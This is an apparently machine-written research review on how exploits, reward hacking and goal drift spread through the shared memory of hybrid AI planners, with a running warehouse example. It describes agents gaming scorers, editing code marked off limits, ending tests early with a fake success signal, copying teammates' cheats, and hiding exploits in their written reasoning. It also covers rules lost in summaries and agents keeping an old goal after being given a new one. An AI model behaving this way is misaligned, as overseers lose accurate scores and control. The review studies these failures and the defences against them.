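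An exploit can also drive out a good program that the search has already found. A language model stores data about each piece of text it reads. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for choosing which 12% of that data to keep. Two searches each produced a rule that scored 95.6 on a reading test, almost equal to the 95.7 that the model scores with all its data. The researchers found that both rules kept everything. A mutation had deleted the few characters of code that shortened the list of data to keep, and the scorer never checked the list's length. With the code repaired, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0.

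In a longer search by the same team, rules had to discard 83%. At round 1,073 the search found a rule that did this and scored 90.7. At round 1,264 it replaced that rule with one that kept everything and scored 95.6, the new best. This time the mutation had changed a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. The search software did not enforce those comments, and its standard prompt for the language model did not mention them.

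In both studies the scorer was ordinary code. The planner's scores depend on labels from a neural network, which can be fooled in other ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account of this from Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second network scored each prompt by how likely the answer was to be unsafe. The search found strange prompts that led this second network to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

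ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles, had a similar problem. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one needed. When the search started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments saying that simple code needed advanced skills, and the second labelled the puzzles accordingly. Both systems used archives that reserve a separate place for each type of candidate, which is meant to stop one kind of program from taking over. In ACES this made the problem worse, because each false comment got its puzzle a separate place in the archive.

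### Out of the archive and into other modules

In the planner, other modules can learn from the spoon program. Suppose the neural module also proposes changes to packing programs and trains on the archive's high-scoring programs, so it learns to add repacking steps. The inference module compares programs with their scores and stores a general rule that repacking improves a program. Both modules work as designed, since the network fits its data and the rule agrees with every recorded score.

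The owner then notices the spoons, corrects the scoring rule and deletes every program that repacks. The network's weights still favour repacking, and the inference module's rule still recommends it. Neither contains a copy of the deleted programs, so searching the store for the exploit's code finds nothing.

Engineers have already used an archive to train a network's weights. The system in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) solves grid puzzles by evolutionary search and then trains its language model on the programs the search produced. For part of this training, it selects programs by comparing their output with known correct answers, a safeguard that the planner lacks. The training also uses programs that did not solve their intended puzzles.

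Networks can also learn exploits from reward during training, without an evolutionary archive. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that a model being trained to do machine-learning tasks shuffled the sample answers that came with a task and submitted them as its own. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four models documents about how a testing program works, then rewarded them for passing its tests. All four learned to interfere with the tests, for example by ending the testing program early with a signal that means success.

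A network might also learn a broader habit than the particular trick. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead to wider misbehaviour, including deception. If the same happened in a hybrid system, correcting the scoring rule for spoons would not remove the broader habit.

Exploits can also pass between learners without any training, as when Vaid's coding agents copied the accepted cheats in their teammates' file. That was one of 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in all. Cheating also spread when agents were placed in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round, even though no entry was marked as accepted. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.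 The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

The habit did not carry over well to new problems. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on their second problem. In another experiment, new agents inherited only the written notes of an earlier agent. On a new problem, 39% of them cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen an empty file. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat stored in shared memory or training data has lasting effects.

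Models differed greatly in whether they copied cheats. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing one. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with other versions. They showed agents ten earlier submissions from a model that had learned to make failing tests appear as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 then used an exploit in 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A designer therefore can't assume that a model is safe in one shared store because it resisted copying in another.

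Hu and colleagues also tested chains of agents, each learning from the one before. Across all tasks, honest solutions gradually reduced the share of exploits. But on hard tasks, where an agent working alone passed honestly at most half the time, some chains kept exploiting after the original source of the exploits had left. In one set of chains, the accompanying justifications also became more frequent and more persuasive with each step.

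Vaid's agents and Hu and colleagues' agents are all language models. A logic engine does not imitate stored code, so the copying rates do not apply to it. It would have to generalise from an exploit's score, and no module in these studies does this. The closest case is EURISKO, which drew a general rule about short-range weapons from battles it had misread.

| Step | Where researchers have observed it | What the evidence lacks |
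|---|---|---|
| A search keeps an exploit and breeds from it | Program search (Oved and colleagues, Poudel and colleagues) | Scores that other modules can change |
| A network trains on programs from a search | Program search (*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*) | A known exploit among those programs |
| A network learns an exploit in training | Coding models (Hu and colleagues) | An evolutionary archive as the source |
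| A learner copies an exploit from a shared record | Teams of language models (Vaid, Hu and colleagues) | Learners of different kinds |
| An inference module generalises from an exploit | EURISKO's weapons rule is the nearest case | An exploit as the starting point |

### Screening candidates before they breed

The obvious defence is to catch exploits before the search builds new programs from them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper that does this. After the scorer has run, a second language-model agent reads each program and rejects any that seem to exploit the scorer. The test task was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636.

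Without screening, the stronger of two models produced programs with scores above ten billion. With screening, the second agent rejected 7.8% of that model's programs, and the best remaining score was a plausible 2.636. The rejection rate was 16.6% when the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The database might have helped them find exploits, but two runs per condition are too few to tell. The second agent found no exploits from the weaker model. However, capability does not reliably predict exploits, because the developers of *Frontis-MA1* saw the problem mainly in their smaller models.

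Screening did not lead to better honest programs, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model. At best, it tied with a search that had no screener and discarded every score above 3 afterwards. Both searches' best honest result was 2.636. With the database, screening did slightly worse, at 2.631. The screener used part of a fixed computing budget, so the search tried about a quarter fewer programs. For this task, a one-line limit on the score did as well as a second agent. Most tasks have no such limit, and guessing one risks throwing away a real discovery.

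The tournament arithmetic shows how good a screener has to be. If it catches a fraction d of the exploit's copies in each generation, a rare exploit's share changes by a factor of about

2 × (1 − d)

so a screener that catches more than half of the copies makes a rare exploit rarer. It has to start early. If the screener catches 60%, the exploit dies out from a share below one third but keeps growing from a share above it, because by then too few honest programs are left to replace the rejected ones.

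This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the screener judges each copy independently. Identical copies tend to get the same verdict, so an exploit that passes once usually keeps passing. Evolution also keeps supplying variants until one gets through. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a similar experience among users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. An agent that criticised each experiment's design beforehand was good at spotting common loopholes, but new exploits still often appeared once the search was running. In one, the program defined a new type of list whose "length" meant something else.

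A screener should also ignore what a program's author writes about it. The developers of ACES solved their problem by showing the labeller only the code, without comments. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the written reasoning of two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their exploits. Code review reduced the number of exploits in the team's final submissions, but reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

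Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if the program stays in the shared store. When Vaid had an AI reviewer judge 172 cheats, the reviewer approved only 1. The file still showed the code, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated. Vesper is better designed in this respect, because only programs that pass the screen enter its database. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats stops the spread.

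It also matters how early a cheat is caught. Vaid found that after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. For the planner, this suggests holding new programs in a separate area until they pass, instead of publishing their scores and correcting them later.

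### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Designers can also limit which parts of a program the search may edit. Poudel and colleagues marked the editable region, but the markers failed because they were only comments. The researchers propose adding about ten lines of code to reject any edit outside that region and a sentence in the prompt to explain the limit. That would have blocked the edit at round 1,264. It would not have blocked the two earlier exploits if the deleted characters had been in the editable region, so the scorer also needs to check the length of the list. Poudel and colleagues report no search with all these changes.

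A program can also exploit a scorer that runs alongside it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes evolved programs that plan data transfers between cloud providers. At least one searched the functions then running, found the scorer's, and used them to test several plans and submit the best. Hu and colleagues built a stricter scorer that runs each solution in a separate process, calls its main function directly, and compares the answers as plain text. This blocks all three exploits they studied. They used it only to check the results of training, so their work does not show what the models would have learned if the stricter scorer had supplied the reward.

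Some submissions passed even the strict scorer without solving the problem, because their code contained the answers to the tests. Separating the scorer does not prevent this if the test cases stay the same. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a similar problem in a search that improved the code around a language model that repairs security bugs. Several evolved versions contained assumptions about the specific bugs the search used as tests. One treated every bug as a program reading past the end of its allotted memory.

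The remedy is to keep some tests hidden until the search has finished. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let language models improve an agent's surrounding code using 160 visible tasks, then froze the result and scored it on 448 others. The code that ran the improvement process stayed fixed throughout. The best model raised the score on the hidden tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, so real progress is still possible with this kind of separation.

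In a hybrid system, moving the scoring code out of the store would stop a module from rewriting the scoring rule, and moving the record of authorship too would block a trick like H59's. But the planner's scorer would still read fragility labels and stacking statements that other modules write. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, the scorer calculated the cost of data-transfer plans from network data that the program itself had submitted, not from the real network, so a program could deliver everything and report a fraction of the true cost. The planner's score would be safer if it included facts that no module can write, such as a count of the items in the crate as it leaves the building.

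### Running the winners again

As another defence, Oved and colleagues re-ran promising programs and checked directly how much of the task they completed. They re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best verified score so far, so each search needed about six re-runs instead of 200. With this check, one strategy's apparent advantage over simple independent sampling on the transaction task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

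Re-running a program helps only if the second test measures something the first one missed. Re-running exposed the skipped transactions because the researchers counted them. But the program submitted the same false data again, so they found the false transfer prices only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

Programs can also behave differently when tested. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment with self-copying programs, in which researchers tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded the faster ones. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying while it ran. This happened through mutation and selection, without a neural network.

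A check at the end of a search can also come too late. In three of the transaction searches, exploits filled the upper part of the archive, and Oved and colleagues had to drop those searches from their corrected comparison. Checking every candidate during the search avoids this. The scorers for the study's two geometry tasks checked every output, and none of the 240 searches on those tasks ended in an exploit.

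Such checks need not make a search less effective. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, compared three program-search systems on ten computing problems with two language models each. ShinkaEvolve, which selects parents only from programs that pass a correctness check, found the best solution in 8 of the 20 cases, and OpenEvolve, which has no such check, did so in 9. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. The equivalent check in the planner would count the spoons in each crate before a program could become a parent.

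## How do goals drift through shared memory?

A planner can end up pursuing a goal its owner never set, even when its scores are accurate. In the warehouse planner, the owner's goal that goods must arrive undamaged is stored in an entry that none of the modules normally reads. That entry could stay unchanged while everything that shapes the packing drifted away from the goal.

### The goal entry and its stand-ins

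The planner's goal resides in four places, and different events change each of them.

| Place | In the planner | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal entry | "goods must arrive undamaged" | an edit by the owner or by any module |
| Subgoals | "empty the loading bay by six o'clock" | new inferences about how to reach the goal |
| Scores and priorities | one point per item, minus five per breach | an edit to the scoring rule, or new labels and statements |
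| Habits in weights | a network's tendency to suggest certain packing steps | training |

An engineer who compares today's goal entry with last year's checks only the top row. Even that check can mislead, because the meaning of a word in the entry may have changed, as it did for "fragile" when the network applied it to shampoo.

Experiments on language-model agents can hold the stated goal fixed and watch what the agent does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. Standing instructions named one goal, either high profits or low carbon emissions, and never changed. Emails and news stories then argued for the other goal without ever ordering a switch. The main drift score was

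drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift in every case.

Later models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a firmly worded goal, and only the oldest model, GPT-4o mini, drifted noticeably over 30 steps. However, the same models did worse when the influence came from a stored record instead of outside pressure.

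### A subgoal that outlives its reason

Suppose forklifts sometimes damage crates that stand in the loading bay overnight.

1. The inference module concludes that an empty bay protects the goods, and stores the subgoal "empty the loading bay by six o'clock".
2. To serve the subgoal, it adds a bonus to the scoring rule for every crate that leaves before six. The search module breeds faster packing programs.
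3. In March the owner fences off the bay. Crates are now safe overnight, so the subgoal no longer protects anything.
4. The bonus stays. The programs keep getting faster and rougher, and more goods break.

If the inference module stored the reason alongside the subgoal, it could withdraw the subgoal when the fence went up. The archive would still be full of fast, rough programs, though, and the bonus might remain too. The timing makes this worse because the bonus arrives every evening, while the breakage reports arrive days later.

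Arike and colleagues built a version of this into their simulation. Agents had to minimise emissions in the long run, but first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size. They then had to notice this, return to the emissions goal and sell the polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 profit-seeking steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases followed the goal in all 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. Across models, agents usually drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones. The planner's archive has the same weakness, since old decisions may stay in place even when new ones follow the right goal.

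The length of the history doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. Most models drifted much less when filler text of equal length replaced the profit-seeking phase. When the phase was kept but the agent's own past replies were replaced with nonsense, the agents tended to keep producing nonsense. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

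An agent can also pick up drift from another agent's record. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini 30 steps into a run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stayed on goal in their own runs, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test in which the goal changed, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

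This is the most important result for a shared store, because it means replacing a drifting module may not help if the replacement reads the old module's records. However, all the models in the takeover test continued the same drifting run, so some of the effect may come from details of that run. In a second simulation, where agents ordered a queue of hospital patients, most models recovered.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one example, an agent finds the actress it needs to answer a question and then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, an agent assigned to check a team's answers keeps rejecting correct ones. The second case resembles a hybrid system, where each module has its own objective. The researchers trained a separate model to watch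 such agents and redirect them. It raised scores on seven question-answering tests by an average of 6.66 points, with less than one intervention per task. The gain shows that redirecting agents helps, but not how many of their failures were drift.

### Rules that fade or harden in summaries

A growing store eventually holds more than a module can read, so many systems replace old entries with summaries. Suppose the owner writes, "Keep heavy goods off glassware, even if that means sending a second crate." A summary shortens this to "Keep heavy goods off glassware where possible." The next summary, written to help the planner finish the day's orders, contains only "Glassware: 14 orders packed, 3 waiting." Later summaries can't restore the rule if they are based only on earlier summaries. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survives four rounds is 0.8⁴, or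 about 41%.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured this kind of loss in seven language models. In one task, an agent learns that it must never email anyone outside the company. It works through a long series of other jobs, the software summarises the history, and the agent then gets a request to email an outside lawyer. No model broke the rule while it was visible. But agents broke the rules in 30% of runs after one round of summarising, and in 78% of runs in a separate test with four rounds.

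The missing text explains most of this. Three other models checked 81 of the summaries and found, by majority vote, that 18 still contained the rule. No agent that received one of those 18 broke the rule, while 40% of the others did. The summaries were deliberately short. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, so a larger memory would lose fewer rules.

Violations didn't rise at all when the software kept a rule in a protected message that it never summarised, but they rose by 45 percentage points when it stored the same rule as a memory entry. Violations of house rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing passwords. Models learn the general norms in training, so a copy remains in the weights after the text has gone, but the weights hold no copy of the owner's rule about glassware.

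Summaries can also make a rule stricter. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. Repeated rewriting turns this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. In the warehouse, "use paper instead of plastic where it works" might become "no plastic", and mugs would then ship without bubble wrap.

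Lam and colleagues propose a measure of such drift after T updates:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

Here M_T is the current memory, K is an ideal record of the truth, and E turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The function sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Nobody has the ideal record, so the paper suggests using an unedited log of observations instead. The paper reports no experiments with the measure.

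The measure treats all differences in meaning alike, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a memory holds 100 unrelated entries and its embedding is the sum of theirs. Deleting the only safety rule gives a similarity of √(99/100), so δ is about 0.005. If a harmless rewording instead leaves every entry with a similarity of 0.9 to its original, δ is about 0.1, or 20 times as much. An alarm based on δ would go off for the rewording and miss the lost rule. Measuring each important rule separately would help, but someone would first have to decide which rules are important.

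### Learning from what scored well

Stored successes can shift a goal towards whatever the score happened to reward. Suppose customers rate deliveries at the door, before they unpack. Crates packed in a rush arrive sooner and get top marks 80% of the time, while carefully packed ones get them 50% of the time. The planner stores only deliveries with top marks and chooses each packing style in proportion to its share of those stored. If it starts with equal numbers of each, the ratio of rushed to careful crates grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in every round. After five rounds it is about 10.5 to 1, so 91% of crates are rushed, even though every module has followed its rules and every rating is genuine.

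Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw something similar in a simulated customer-service agent. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. When the researchers tested it at round 60, its safety had collapsed. They also gave seven leading models invented histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. The models followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Telling them to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the figure to 51.4%.

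Even a history of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and let agents collect experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that agents carried out rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points in all 21 combinations of seven models and three sets of tests.

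A control experiment suggests that the content of the memories makes agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. When GPT-4o kept adding memories as it worked, the share of harmful browser requests it carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38%. They explain that the stored experience shows how to complete a task but never when to refuse one. Agents that also stored their refusals became safer, but they refused more harmless requests too.

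An agent can also learn a lesson that is correct in one setting and apply it in another where it is wrong. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems and an optional calculation tool. Models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for working without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem, so skipping the tool made sense there. On a hard problem a correct answer earned 5 points, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. After five rounds of easy problems, a model trained to use the tool used it less on hard ones, down from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

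The same team also had eight agents, trained against collusion, play a game with a shared history in which colluding succeeded only if enough of them joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes entered the history and collusion increased. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding. A shared record of results can therefore also protect a goal, provided that bad behaviour fails visibly and soon, but breakages in the warehouse don't show up visibly or soon.

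Usefulness scores may not reveal that an agent's goals have drifted. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that write and reuse their own skills in 21 settings. Learning made them more useful in 15 settings and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of nine models, found that biased user feedback made the effects of bad memories worse over time. Correcting the memory helped more than adding safety instructions.

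### A constant that another module can edit

The search module treats the penalty of five points per stacking breach as fixed, but the inference module can treat it as an estimate. Suppose the delivery records show that only one breach in ten has broken anything. The inference module infers that five points would be right if every breach caused a breakage, so it lowers the penalty to 0.5.

At the old penalty, program A, which packs 40 items with three breaches, scored lower than program B, which packs 36 with none. At the new penalty, A scores 40 − 1.5 = 38.5 and wins. A outranks B whenever the penalty is below 4/3 per breach. But the one-in-ten figure comes from weeks when the search avoided breaches, so the few that remained were mild, such as a toolbox resting on the corner of a mug box. Once programs with breaches can win, the search puts toolboxes directly on top of the mugs. The inference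 module averaged its records correctly, the search module maximised its score correctly, and neither changed the goal entry.

The experiment closest to shared memory is in Chen's study, which separates the model that writes a summary from the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it acted on its own summaries and in 53% when it acted on summaries by DeepSeek-V4. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the gap is large. An agent's apparent safety may therefore depend on what writes its summaries.

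Goals can also drift through delegation, since each agent takes the previous agent's instructions as given. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding team in which permission to inspect files turns into permission to edit them. The paper calls the general problem "constraint drift" and sorts it into five modes, covering memory, authority, information flow, record-keeping and the pressure to succeed.

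The paper proposes these modes, but its measurements concern leaks of private information in 4,979 recorded runs of agent teams. Private information leaked in 27.2% of final answers, while 68.8% of runs had leaks in messages between agents and 46.7% had leaks in shared memory. A simulated filter on the final answers cut their leak rate to 2.9% but left the other two rates unchanged. A system can therefore violate a constraint internally while its final answers appear to comply. These measurements don't show drift, which would require the constraint to have held earlier and then weakened.

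### When several parts learn at once

Shao and colleagues come closest to testing a whole system. They studied agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows), but tested each kind of change separately. The table shows two of their results alongside two from the other teams.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of programming strategies (Shao and colleagues) | harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
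| Workflow (Shao and colleagues) | harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Memory of harmless tasks, GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | harmful browser requests carried out | 37% | 51% |
| History of easy problems, tool-trained model (Han and colleagues) | hard problems solved | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The seemingly harmless new workflow generated three answers and picked one. In one case the researchers examined, the selection step favored the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful. Safety also fell in every model that trained on tasks it had generated itself. Extra safety training raised one such model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Agents built on eight models created or used tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases, though there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

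No published test seems to let weights, memory, tools and workflow all change in one agent. The separate losses can't simply be added up, because one part might catch another's mistakes, or two changes that are mild alone might amplify each other, like the two modules that each halved their own error. One likely source of trouble is that, as *CoEvolve* (2026) notes, systems that adapt several components at once don't explicitly keep the agents' ways of working together in line with the memories that support them.

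All the agents in these studies are language models with some form of memory, so the results on copying are weak evidence of how a logic engine would behave. The loss of rules in summaries is more likely to affect other kinds of modules, because no module can follow a rule that is no longer in memory. Selection by past success should also occur in hybrid systems, since evolutionary search selects this way by design.

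Much of the remaining literature classifies risks, which helps engineers decide where to look, but does not measure how often failures occur. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes five domains in which unsafe changes can persist, from an agent's memory to the procedures it uses to improve itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that selection could eliminate safety tools from an agent's collection. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair entries derived from a bad one, or on what happens when the agent resumes learning after a repair.

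### When is a changed goal a mistake?

Some changes to a goal are improvements. For example, dropping the subgoal about the loading bay would have been sensible when the fence went up. A change counts as drift only if it leads away from what the owner intended and nobody decided on it, and we can't determine either from the text of the store.

A test that reads only the memory store cannot tell whether the penalty's fall from 5 to 0.5 was warranted learning or drift. Two warehouses could have identical stores, so the test would give the same result for both, even if the edit was warranted in only one. In the first warehouse, the edit is warranted because the owner has started putting mugs in padded sleeves, so a breach rarely does harm, and has agreed to the lower penalty. In the second, it is drift because the mugs are as exposed as before and nobody has agreed to the change.

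An entry reading "approved by the owner" would help only if the modules couldn't write it themselves. Chen tested a related weakness by having the software restore the original rule after every summary. This stopped the violations, but a message posing as a policy update from the operator raised them to 17%. Marking the original rule as impossible to override lowered them only to 10%. Chen concludes that real authority has to reach the agent through a channel outside the text it reads.

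Preventing all changes to an agent's goals is not a solution either, because some changes are legitimate. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the agents' standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A system that restored its original goal after every edit would fail in the same way. Lam and colleagues concede that a strict filter on new memories might reject a user's change of address, and say that distinguishing drift from a legitimate update remains an unsolved problem.

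A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its original goal, whether or not that goal was a good one. In the hospital simulation, the agents' instructions were to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in scored badly, though many people would prefer what it did.

Judging a change by its results is more informative. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) measures how much an agent improves after an update, how much it loses on tasks it could already do, and what share of accepted updates later cause unsafe or wrong behaviour in held-out tests. Someone outside the system still has to choose the tests and decide what counts as wrong. The survey by Chen and colleagues adds that a local success is evidence that a lesson is useful, but does not justify applying it more widely. The maths agents that gave up their tool are an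 example. A fair test of the planner's penalty would be to pack some crates under each value and count the broken mugs. The owner would then have to decide how many extra broken mugs to accept for fuller crates.

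## What must be recorded to trace one part's influence on another?

Suppose an auditor finds that the warehouse planner's penalty has fallen from 5 to 0.5. The store holds the new number, but the auditor also needs its provenance, including which module changed it and on what evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in language-model agents, recommends recording the source, author, time, supporting evidence, confidence and update history of every write to memory, along with the operation that produced it. In a hybrid system, the author field must include the module's version number, because the neural module changes every weekend.

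Reads must be logged too, including what the store returned and what the module then decided. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) distinguishes a retrieval gap, where the right evidence was in memory but never reached the model, from a synthesis gap, where the model received the evidence and still answered wrongly. Without a log of reads, an investigator sees only the wrong answer and can't tell which gap caused it.

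### From a broken vase back to a photograph

A customer reports that the glass vase in crate 812 arrived broken. The supplier's photograph, number 17, had shown only the vase's cardboard box. The planner's log contains these records.

| Record | Time | Module and version | Entries read | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 02:10 | neural, version 14 | photograph 17 | score the product | label "vase, fragile, 0.10" |
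| 2 | Monday 02:15 | inference, version 3 | the vase's label, the stacking rule | apply the rule | "the vase may carry heavy goods" |
| 3 | Monday 09:30 | search, version 8 | the statement about the vase, the scoring rule, programs 210 and 305 | crossover, then scoring | program 388, score 37 |
| 4 | Tuesday 11:05 | search, version 8 | program 388, the statement about the vase | pack crate 812 | toolbox placed on the vase |

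The auditor works backwards from record 4. Program 388 put the toolbox on the vase after the store returned the statement that the vase may carry heavy goods. The inference module had derived that statement correctly from a label of 0.10. The label is the mistake, because it came from a photograph of a box. The auditor can then search forwards for every record that lists the label, or anything derived from it, among its reads. This search finds other crates at risk and program 388, which was scored as if the vase were sturdy.

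The forward search has to be complete, so it can't rely on similarity of meaning, the usual way to search an agent's memory. Adam (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents*, compared a memory searched this way with a graph of linked, typed records. On questions that required every matching item, the graph scored 1.00 and the similarity search 0.18. Adam's company sells the graph software, but the gap is plausible because similarity search returns only the few closest matches. However, listing all 122 items in one set used 78,000 to 167,000 language-model tokens, compared with roughly 35,000 for an ordinary lookup.

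The log also has to keep old values. If the next retraining overwrites 0.10 with 0.85, a later auditor will see the broken vase and the correct label, but not the wrong value that came before it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, found that a memory rewritten in place by a language model correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past. Their own system, which keeps old entries and marks them as superseded, answered all of them correctly.

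The log must also record queries that return nothing. In the planner's original design, the inference module writes only prohibitions, so a low label produces no statement. The search module queries for what may not stand on the vase, gets an empty answer and places the toolbox there. Unless the log contains the empty answer, the placement can't be traced back beyond the search module.

*MemShift* (2026), a study of memories that language models derive from personal data, points out that even a full log of reads only approximates influence. A module may read twenty entries and use two. A complete trace can also lead to false information because, as Joshi notes, provenance establishes what a source supports, not what is true. Adam's team found that a misleading note attached to a code change had put a wrong reason into the graph, with its source correctly recorded.

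The storage needed depends heavily on how the designer arranges the links. Suppose version 14 trained on 10,000 delivery records and then labelled 5,000 products. Linking every label to every delivery record takes 50 million links. Giving the training run its own record, linked to each delivery record and each label, takes only 15,000. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports measured sizes for a graph that records who wrote and read each entry, what it came from and which action it supported. One round of work by four agents produced about 40 items and 247 links. A reduced graph with 25 items and 71 links worked almost as well.

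Modules must not be able to edit the log, or a rule like EURISKO's H59 could add its own name to the log. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) protects each entry with a cryptographic signature in under a millisecond. However, when a language model writes an entry, the recorded links to earlier entries are weighted estimates.

### Withdrawing what rested on a mistake

Once the auditor has corrected the label, the planner should withdraw the conclusions that depended on it and keep the rest. Truth maintenance systems have done this since the 1970s. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises the version that Jon Doyle published in 1979. Doyle's system stores every conclusion with its justifications. Each justification lists the statements that the system must believe for the conclusion to follow, and any that it must *not* believe. A conclusion is "in" while at least one of its justifications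 holds, and otherwise "out".

The second list handles conclusions that depend on the absence of a prohibition. For example, "the toolbox may stand on the vase" can depend on the absence of "the vase is fragile". The system withdraws that conclusion as soon as it accepts that the vase is fragile.

Suppose the vase weighs 4 kilograms, and the planner holds four statements:

- L: the vase's fragility label is 0.10.
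- W: the vase weighs 4 kilograms.
- H: the vase may carry heavy goods. Its only justification is L.
- B: the vase goes in the bottom layer. One justification is H, because goods that can carry a load go at the bottom. The other is W, because everything over 3 kilograms goes there too.

When the auditor withdraws L, H goes out. B loses one justification but stays in because W still supports it, so the vase remains in the bottom layer with nothing heavy on top. If the planner had deleted everything downstream of L, it would have lost B as well.

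Doyle's system also rejects circular support. If "the vase is sturdy" and "the vase may carry heavy goods" justify each other, the system stops accepting both when it stops accepting the photograph. Non-Axiomatic Logic uses evidential bases to guard against a similar loop when a system adds up evidence.

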